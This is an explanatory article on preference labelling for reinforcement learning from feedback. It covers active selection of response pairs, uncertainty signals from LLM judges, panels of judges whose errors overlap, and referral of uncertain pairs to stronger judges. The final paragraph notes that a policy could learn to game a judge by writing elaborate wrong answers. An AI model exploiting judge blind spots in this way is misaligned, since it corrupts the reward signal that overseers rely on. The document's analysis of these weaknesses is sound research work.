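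The argument also requires the true quality to lie within the estimated range. If all the ensemble members underrate a response by more than their disagreement suggests, even an optimistic rule may never select it for comparison.

A good response also has to be among the candidates. If the policy writes one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a pool of 100 candidates contains it about 1 per cent of the time. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, address this by changing how the policy trains. Their method, XPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In each round, a person compares a response from the current policy with one from the original policy. XPO then minimises

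DPO loss + α × Σ log π(original policy's response),

where π is the new policy's probability for a response and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term makes the original policy's usual responses less likely, which leaves more probability for responses that nobody has compared yet. The DPO loss counteracts this where the labels favour the usual responses.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy with a manageable number of labels, even if the original policy rarely produces good responses. The proof assumes that:

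- labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula for a single reward function
- the total reward is bounded
- each new token changes the text in a deterministic way
- there is a limit to how much the policy has to explore.

Language models satisfy the condition on tokens. Annotators with opposed or circular preferences violate the one on labels.

They also prove that online DPO, which collects labels on the current policy's responses, can fail without such a bonus. Their example has two possible responses, and the original policy almost never gives the better one. With a KL coefficient of β, there is a fixed chance that the policy stays well short of the optimum for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 6 rounds if β is 0.05 and 134,000 if β is 0.01.

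### Early savings with simulated labels

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared several selection rules in 2024. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and the system chose two to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice. After every 32 labels, the system updated its own reward model, which consisted of small heads on Gemini Nano's fixed features.

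Passive selection took two responses at random. Boltzmann selection used a single reward score r and chose responses with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), so a small τ made high-scoring responses much more likely to be chosen. The other two rules, double Thompson sampling and infomax, used an ensemble of ten heads. Infomax chose the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference. To measure progress, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses and calculated how often the simulator preferred it to an ordinary response.

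Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive selection achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Boltzmann selection was the best rule without uncertainty estimates, but it fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first, then dropped well below double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses to gain information about them even after earlier labels had shown they were poor.

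They also tracked the systems' predictions for one pair of answers to the same prompt. The simulator preferred the first answer 57.5 per cent of the time. The double Thompson sampling system sometimes predicted that the second would win, but its range of plausible probabilities for the first answer winning always extended above 0.5, and it eventually corrected the mistake, whereas the Boltzmann system settled on the wrong prediction.

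These savings occurred despite very noisy labels. When the simulator judged the same pair twice, it gave the same label only about 62 per cent of the time, as expected if the better response won about three comparisons in four. However, the systems trained only on their latest 3,200 labels. A system with 3,000 labels could still use all of them, while one with 30,000 had discarded almost 90 per cent. Part of the tenfold saving may therefore have arisen because the passive system discarded most of its labels.

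The policy stayed fixed in those experiments, but Liu and colleagues trained the policy and an ensemble reward model together, using Thompson sampling to select responses. They tested policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. To reach a given win rate, their system needed fewer labels than XPO, online DPO with ordinary samples, or active preference learning (APL), which selects pairs using the policy's own probabilities. A model again supplied the labels and judged the results.

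### Separating online training from exploration

Asghari and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices simulated the labels.

Their reward model has a main head and 100 ensemble members. Each member's score is the main head's score plus the outputs of a trained network and a fixed random prior network. The trained networks have two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the prior networks have two of 256. Together, these 200 networks add less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters. Only the main head's errors change the backbone.

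At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. For every pair of responses to a prompt, the system calculates the variance of the 100 ensemble members' predicted preferences and sends the pair with the largest variance to the simulator. One prompt was to classify a passage's sentiment as positive or negative. The variance was largest for the answers "positive" and "Neutral", and smallest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would provide almost no information.

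The reward model and the policy both update before the next batch. The policy's update makes a response more or less likely according to the signal

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in the pair. Each pair enters the update in both orders. Without ε, a prediction of 0.7 gives signals of +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. In that version, performance rose at first and then collapsed. Making ε slightly positive prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

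Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | Policy training | Pair labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original policy | After all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Most recent policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Online with exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Largest variance among 16 |

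Online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Uncertainty explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the online method also labels the current policy's responses and updates continually. Those changes alone, tested with random pairs, gave a large improvement over offline training, and using uncertainty to choose the pairs gave another large improvement. The exploration method also had a larger main head, but using that head in the other methods did not improve them.

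The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels under exploration matching a billion under offline training. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments went no further than 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

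The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the test shares the weaknesses of other gold-model experiments. Unlike real annotators, the simulated ones also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

Choosing the pair with the largest variance worked well in the 2026 comparison, although the same rule fell behind in the 2024 experiments. The likely reason is that the policy in 2026 improved during data collection, so it produced fewer poor responses for the rule to waste labels on than a fixed policy would. The 2026 comparison did not include double Thompson sampling, which might have done even better.

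### When two good responses make a poor comparison

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selection rules designed to find the best responses did worse than choosing pairs at random. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of heads on a fixed reward-model backbone estimated the quality of the responses, and each selection rule chose one pair per prompt for a large language model to label. The researchers then used each set of labels to train a new reward model and, with DPO, a new policy.

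Two rules are designed to pair responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that scores highest in one random draw of plausible scores with the one that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's highest plausible score and the other's lowest. With ranges of one standard deviation, DeltaUCB would choose X and Z in the worked example, because X could score as high as 4.58 and Z as low as −2.

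The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages the gains on four benchmarks, and the reward-model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2. The last column gives the labelling model's average scores, out of five, for the preferred and rejected responses.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model | Preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.52 / 3.56 |
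| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.67 / 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.86 / 4.58 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.75 / 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.71 / 2.11 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.55 / 2.92 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as designed, but the two responses in a pair were so similar in quality that DPO could learn little from comparing them. Such close comparisons were more useful in the 2024 experiments, where the reward model had to pick the best of 100 candidates and therefore had to learn to tell the top responses apart.

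The infomax rule in this comparison differs from the one that Asghari and colleagues used. It gives each response its own range of plausible scores and selects the pair whose predicted preference could vary most if each score could fall anywhere in its range. In the worked example, with ranges of one standard deviation, it would choose X and Y, the only pair on which all four members agree. The rule's poor result for policies therefore doesn't show that choosing by the variance of members' predictions would also fail.

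The new rules' advantage over random choice is convincing only for policies. When the researchers repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, the policy gained an average of 11.4 points with double reversed Thompson sampling and 10.1 with DeltaUCB. The reward model gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as the 27.8 it gained with random choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* suggests that reward models benefit more from varied pairs than from large differences in quality.

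Even for policies, uncertainty may contribute little to the gain. The method in the last row of the table always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the best policy. It was much worse for training reward models and also did worse with two alternatives to DPO. Random choice did remarkably well with those alternatives, but only with large datasets. The most informative missing comparison is with a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average scores and ignores the spread of each response's scores.

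### When random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the APL rule in online DPO with policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. APL first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. A response's implied reward depends on how much more likely the policy makes it than the original policy does. When GPT-5 labelled and judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the policy trained with random selection beat the starting model in 54.7 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained with APL did so in 49.0 per cent. Random selection also did better than APL with two smaller GPT-5 models as judges.

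APL sometimes seemed to prevent training from collapsing. With a small Gemma policy and labels from a safety reward model, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection and stayed level under APL. The standard deviation across the three random-selection runs was 15.9 points, because some runs collapsed and others did not. But APL did not protect a Llama policy trained on another dataset, where accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points under APL and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

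This is weak evidence against ensembles, because APL doesn't use one. APL's entropy formula also adds up the uncertainty of every token, so it may favour prompts that need long answers over prompts where a label would be useful. Asghari and colleagues avoided this risk by taking prompts in random order and using uncertainty only to select the responses.

Random choice should do about as well as any rule if all the pairs are similarly informative. Oh and colleagues suggest that this explains their result, since the current policy's responses are already relevant to what it needs to learn. The variety of the candidates matters for the same reason. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* used only the 15 largest of its 30 models, the resulting policy was much worse. Using the five largest and five smallest models together produced a policy nearly as good as using all 30.

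Poor uncertainty estimates also remove much of the benefit. Gleave and Irving selected the most uncertain of 16 random pairs, and the highest correlation they measured between uncertainty and true error was 0.36. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the selected pair's error is on average 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. Perfect estimates would raise this to 1.77. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, the backbone mattered more than the uncertainty method, so a better backbone may reduce the number of labels needed more than a better selection rule would.

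Careful selection can still beat random choice when labels are noisy, although noise makes every comparison less informative. Dwaracherla and colleagues saved many labels even though their simulator often gave contradictory ones. Noise does more harm when it is concentrated on certain pairs and the selection rule doesn't separate it from uncertainty that more labels would reduce. A rule that picks pairs with predictions near 0.5 has this problem. Ensemble disagreement can have it too, because the members of a small ensemble trained on few labels may disagree most where the labels have been inconsistent.

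Most of the evidence for large savings comes from experiments in which another model supplied the labels. Gleave and Irving used human labels and found no significant gain, though they selected from a fixed pool of summaries and their uncertainty estimates were poor. No comparable experiment has yet shown whether human labels would produce the savings that Asghari and colleagues found with a simulator.

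The value of selection also depends on how long a label takes. In Oh and colleagues' tests, each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random choice. If a person needs five minutes for a comparison, saving one label per round would make up for the extra time. But if a language model can label a pair in a second, a developer could use the extra time to label many more random pairs.

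## Can repeated sampling from a judge, or a panel of judges, measure uncertainty?

A language model that labels pairs in place of a person can also serve as the reward model: its prompt contains a question and two responses, and it writes a verdict on which response is better, often after some reasoning. A program then converts the verdict into a reward, such as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Researchers call such a model a judge, and it offers several signals of uncertainty:

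- the share of verdicts for each response when the judge answers the same question many times
- the probability that the model gives to the verdict token, for example "A" instead of "B"
- the confidence that the judge states in words or numbers, such as "80 per cent"
- disagreement between its verdicts when the two responses swap places in the prompt.

### Twelve verdicts out of sixteen

Suppose a judge compares the same two responses 16 times and picks A in 12 of them. The share for A is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/16), or 0.11. With 1,600 samples the standard error would be 0.011, so the share would precisely estimate how often this judge picks A. But if the judge overrates long answers and A is the longer one, that bias affects every sample. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that a judge's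 bias doesn't shrink with more samples.

Taking the majority verdict can make errors more frequent. If each sample has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority verdict is wrong 79 per cent of the time with 15 samples and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

Samples vary because each token is chosen at random, and the temperature setting controls how random that choice is. Suppose a judge writes its verdict immediately and gives response A a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability rises to 0.90, at 2 it falls to 0.63, and at zero the judge always picks A. The judge's weights and the information it has about the two responses are the same in all four cases.

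If a judge answers immediately, repeated sampling is only a slow way to estimate the verdict token's probability, which the model computes in a single run. Sampling adds information if the judge reasons first, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different verdicts. A split of 12 to 4 among the sampled verdicts then measures how much the verdict depends on the line of reasoning.

This differs from a posterior over reward functions, the spread of reward functions that remain plausible given the preference data, because all 16 verdicts come from one set of weights. In the earlier example of two pairs that differ only in a joke, sampling each pair separately treats the two verdicts as independent. That assumption is right if annotators are evenly divided, but not if the judge hasn't learned whether people like jokes.

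Repeated sampling shows whether a single verdict is stable, though a stable verdict may still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges repeatedly on 29 tasks and found that it took an average of 11 trials for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95 per cent probability. A judge needs many more trials when its verdicts are more evenly split. By my calculation, a judge that picks A 75 per cent of the time needs 9 trials for the majority to favour A with 95 per cent probability, and one that picks A 55 per cent of the time needs about 270.

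### How well the signals match accuracy

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared sampled verdicts with stated confidence for judges that reason before answering. They drew ten verdicts per pair and used the share of the most common verdict as the confidence in that verdict. They also trained a probe, a linear formula that predicts from the judge's activations whether its verdict is right. The probe needs labelled verdicts for training, but afterwards it needs only one run of the judge per pair.

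The table shows the expected calibration error for two of their judges on four tests. Only the first two tests resemble the probe's training data.

| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Share of 10 verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
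| Qwen 32B, correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, human preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, yet the share of samples that agreed on a verdict was usually a worse calibrated measure of confidence than the confidence the judge stated. Using this share tended to make the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so no single correction would suit both. The share was better calibrated than stated confidence on RewardBench because these judges get most of its pairs right, and overconfidence does little harm to calibration when nearly every verdict is correct.

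Better calibration did not improve error detection. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, the probe's calibration error was roughly half that of Llama 70B's stated confidence. But both signals had an AUROC of 0.58 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, only slightly better than guessing.

Verdict-token probabilities and stated probabilities tend to have opposite strengths. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both on 490 pairs, sorting the predictions into five bins and comparing predicted with actual win rates. The gap averaged 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Where the token probability for A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61 per cent of the time.

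*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated but useless for ranking. With Llama 70B on human comparisons from MT-Bench, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.185 and 0.74 for token probabilities. Across four judges and three datasets, the AUROC of stated confidence never exceeded 0.502.

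These judges were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, and newer models give more informative probabilities. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a verdict and a probability. That probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of text. Judges also checked 200 general answers for made-up claims, without any reference material. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance, but its average confidence was 96 per cent.

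### Swapping the order

Judges often favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Badshah and colleagues therefore run the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities that A is better. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, the average is 0.5, because the judge's apparent confidence came entirely from position. The average is also 0.5 if the judge gives 0.5 in both orders, so the average doesn't distinguish position bias from indecision, but the verdict deserves little trust in either case.

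Averaging over both orders improved the AUROC in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, though sometimes by only 0.001. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for a single order. Averaging also worked better than checking only whether the two verdicts agreed, which treats narrow and strong preferences alike.

An alternative called simulated annotators is closer to an ensemble. It gives the judge five sets of example judgements, as if each set had been written by a different person, and measures how often the resulting verdicts agree. On the two smaller Qwen judges, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.69, while averaging over both orders gave 0.69 to 0.81 with fewer runs.

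Whether swapping the order of the responses adds anything depends on how confident the judge is when the swap changes its verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* focuses on JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence was below 0.9 on 92 of them, so a confidence threshold would already have caught nearly all of them. Averaging over the two orders therefore left JEV's AUROC almost unchanged. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 52 per cent of the verdicts that flipped, and averaging raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

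### Accepting only the confident verdicts

A developer can use any of these signals to accept some verdicts and set the rest aside. But accepting only verdicts with a stated or computed confidence above 90 per cent does not guarantee that 90 per cent of them are right. When Badshah and colleagues tried this with Llama 70B as the judge on MT-Bench, 81 per cent of the verdicts passed the threshold, and 18 per cent of those were wrong.

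Their method chooses the threshold from labelled pairs instead. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α, it looks for the loosest threshold at which

number of accepted errors ≤ α × number of accepted verdicts − 1.

With α at 10 per cent, 100 accepted verdicts may include at most nine errors. The limit is nine rather than ten to allow for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. The guarantee holds on average for new pairs from the same source as the labelled ones, whatever the quality of the judge.

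A poor signal makes the method reject more verdicts. The table shows the judge's error rate when it decides every pair, and the share of pairs it could decide with a target error rate of 10 per cent. The actual error rates among accepted verdicts were 9.7 to 9.9 per cent.

| Judge | Dataset | Errors if it decides everything | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% |
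| Qwen 7B | Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama 70B | Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 13.4% | 93.5% |

With a target error rate of 5 per cent on MT-Bench, Llama 70B could decide only 7 per cent of pairs and Qwen 7B only 2 per cent. Human labels on such pairs are inconsistent, so no judge could be right 95 per cent of the time on some of the undecided pairs.

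The guarantee is hard to use in reinforcement learning, because the policy's responses soon stop resembling the labelled pairs. It also covers only the overall error rate, so a judge could meet the 10 per cent target even if 30 per cent of its accepted verdicts on one subject were wrong.

### Panels of different models

Judges from different developers have different weights, so their disagreement can reveal errors that repeated samples from one judge would all share. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from separate families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost, and it was less biased towards answers from its own members' families.

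A panel's disagreement reveals more about uncertainty when its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

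These shared errors distort evaluations because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The judges in that study therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own developer. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

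(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies but independent errors would show. For example, two models that each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each answer instead of only their top choices.

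Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models without access to the correct answers. The score a judge gave a model correlated with how similar the two were, at 0.84 on average. This is partly because accurate models tend to be similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

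Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. Replacing a panel's models with more capable ones may therefore make each verdict more accurate but agreement between the verdicts less informative.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in a test had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for equivalent independent members, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent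 to 2.0.

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel's majority would have been right on about 94 per cent of items in the main test. It was right on 72.0 per cent, while the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7 per cent and its best member 95.5 per cent. A panel can still be useful, because finding its best member requires labelled data, and Verga and colleagues found that a panel can beat one particular large judge.

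Disagreement within the panel was still informative. The nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while majority verdicts with at least one dissenter were wrong 36.9 per cent of the time. Flagging every item with a dissenter would have caught about 90 per cent of the majority's errors, but at 68 per cent of all items flagged. The errors it missed would have looked unusually safe, because if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

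Using judges from different developers didn't help much. Pairs of judges from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable annotators, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to an independent panel.

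Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, since people often disagree about such sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes. By the same measure, Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the nine judges.

Adding more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of task and found them worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduces the split in people's labels. For example, if people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent across three labels, one person's label has an expected squared error of 0.54 as a forecast of those shares. The average of m people's labels has an expected squared error of 0.54/m, so a panel with an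 error of 0.18 is worth three people. On the three datasets, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people, and the estimates for an unlimited number of similar judges were only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

The choice of members mattered more, because the strongest judges duplicated one another's votes. For panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

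*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that keeping the whole panel of judges usually gives better probabilities than dropping the least accurate ones, as long as some labelled pairs are available for calibration. For example, a judge that is right on only 30 per cent of pairs is as informative as one that is right on 70 per cent, provided the labels are used to detect that its verdicts need reversing. This doesn't conflict with Kohli's result, because a panel's probabilities can improve while its majority verdicts stay the same.

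### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

If a strong judge is too slow to assess every pair, a faster model can decide the easy ones. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues did this with their distance-aware reward model. It sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1 when the pair is far enough from the training data in feature space, rather than when its predicted probability is near 0.5.

The threshold determines how many pairs the judge receives. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and the time taken to evaluate all its pairs, compared with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

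| Share referred | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3%, 107 s | 87.3%, 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0%, 156 s | 87.2%, 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2%, 245 s | 87.5%, 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6%, 540 s | 88.2%, 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6%, 609 s | 89.1%, 541 s |
| All | 92.3%, 1,113 s | 92.3%, 1,113 s |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were harder. Even so, sending it the most uncertain 9.2 per cent of pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending a random 42.5 per cent, in less than half the time. Based on the earlier breakdown by subject, much of this advantage may come from identifying subjects where the reward model is weak.

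Xu and colleagues also used the system in reinforcement learning. The policy generated four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and each response's advantage was its average difference in reward from the other three. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, the system converted its verdict to a probability near 0 or 1, or to 0.5 for a tie, and then to a difference in reward (a probability of 0.99, for example, becomes a difference of 4.6 points). The system therefore treats the judge's preferences as almost certain, although the judge can be wrong.

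| Pairs referred during training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Both columns show the policy's win rate against a standard set of answers. The gains are small, and the differences between runs may be partly due to chance. A policy trained with 6.4 per cent random referrals won 26.5 per cent on Arena-Hard, less than with no referrals, and it's hard to see why a few better verdicts would make the policy worse.

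More recent work replaces the reward model with an inexpensive judge and uses that judge's own confidence to decide when to consult a more expensive one. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV assesses each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 decides the pair if JEV's average confidence is below 0.9. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs, then tested it on other pairs.

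| Test pairs | JEV alone | With referral | GPT-6 alone | Share referred | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

On RewardBench, the combination beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes, and JEV made most of its mistakes when its confidence was low. On a larger set of 4,850 judgements, with the same threshold, the combination was 90.2 per cent accurate, compared with 89.0 per cent for random referral at equal cost. The savings shrink when the questions are hard for the cheaper judge. In a later test on 570 new pairs, with stricter thresholds, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but referred 74 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6.

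The same study tried a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the first stage, letting it decide a pair itself if its two scores differed by at least 4 points. The combination was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 on RewardBench but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench, where a large score gap was a less reliable sign that the reward model was right.

Referral can't correct an error that both judges make, and GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. It also can't correct an error that the first judge makes confidently, because the second judge never receives the pair. Among the pairs JEV would have decided itself, it was wrong on 7.9 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborately written and 1.5 per cent when the right answer was. A policy trained against such a system could learn to exploit this by writing elaborate wrong answers.
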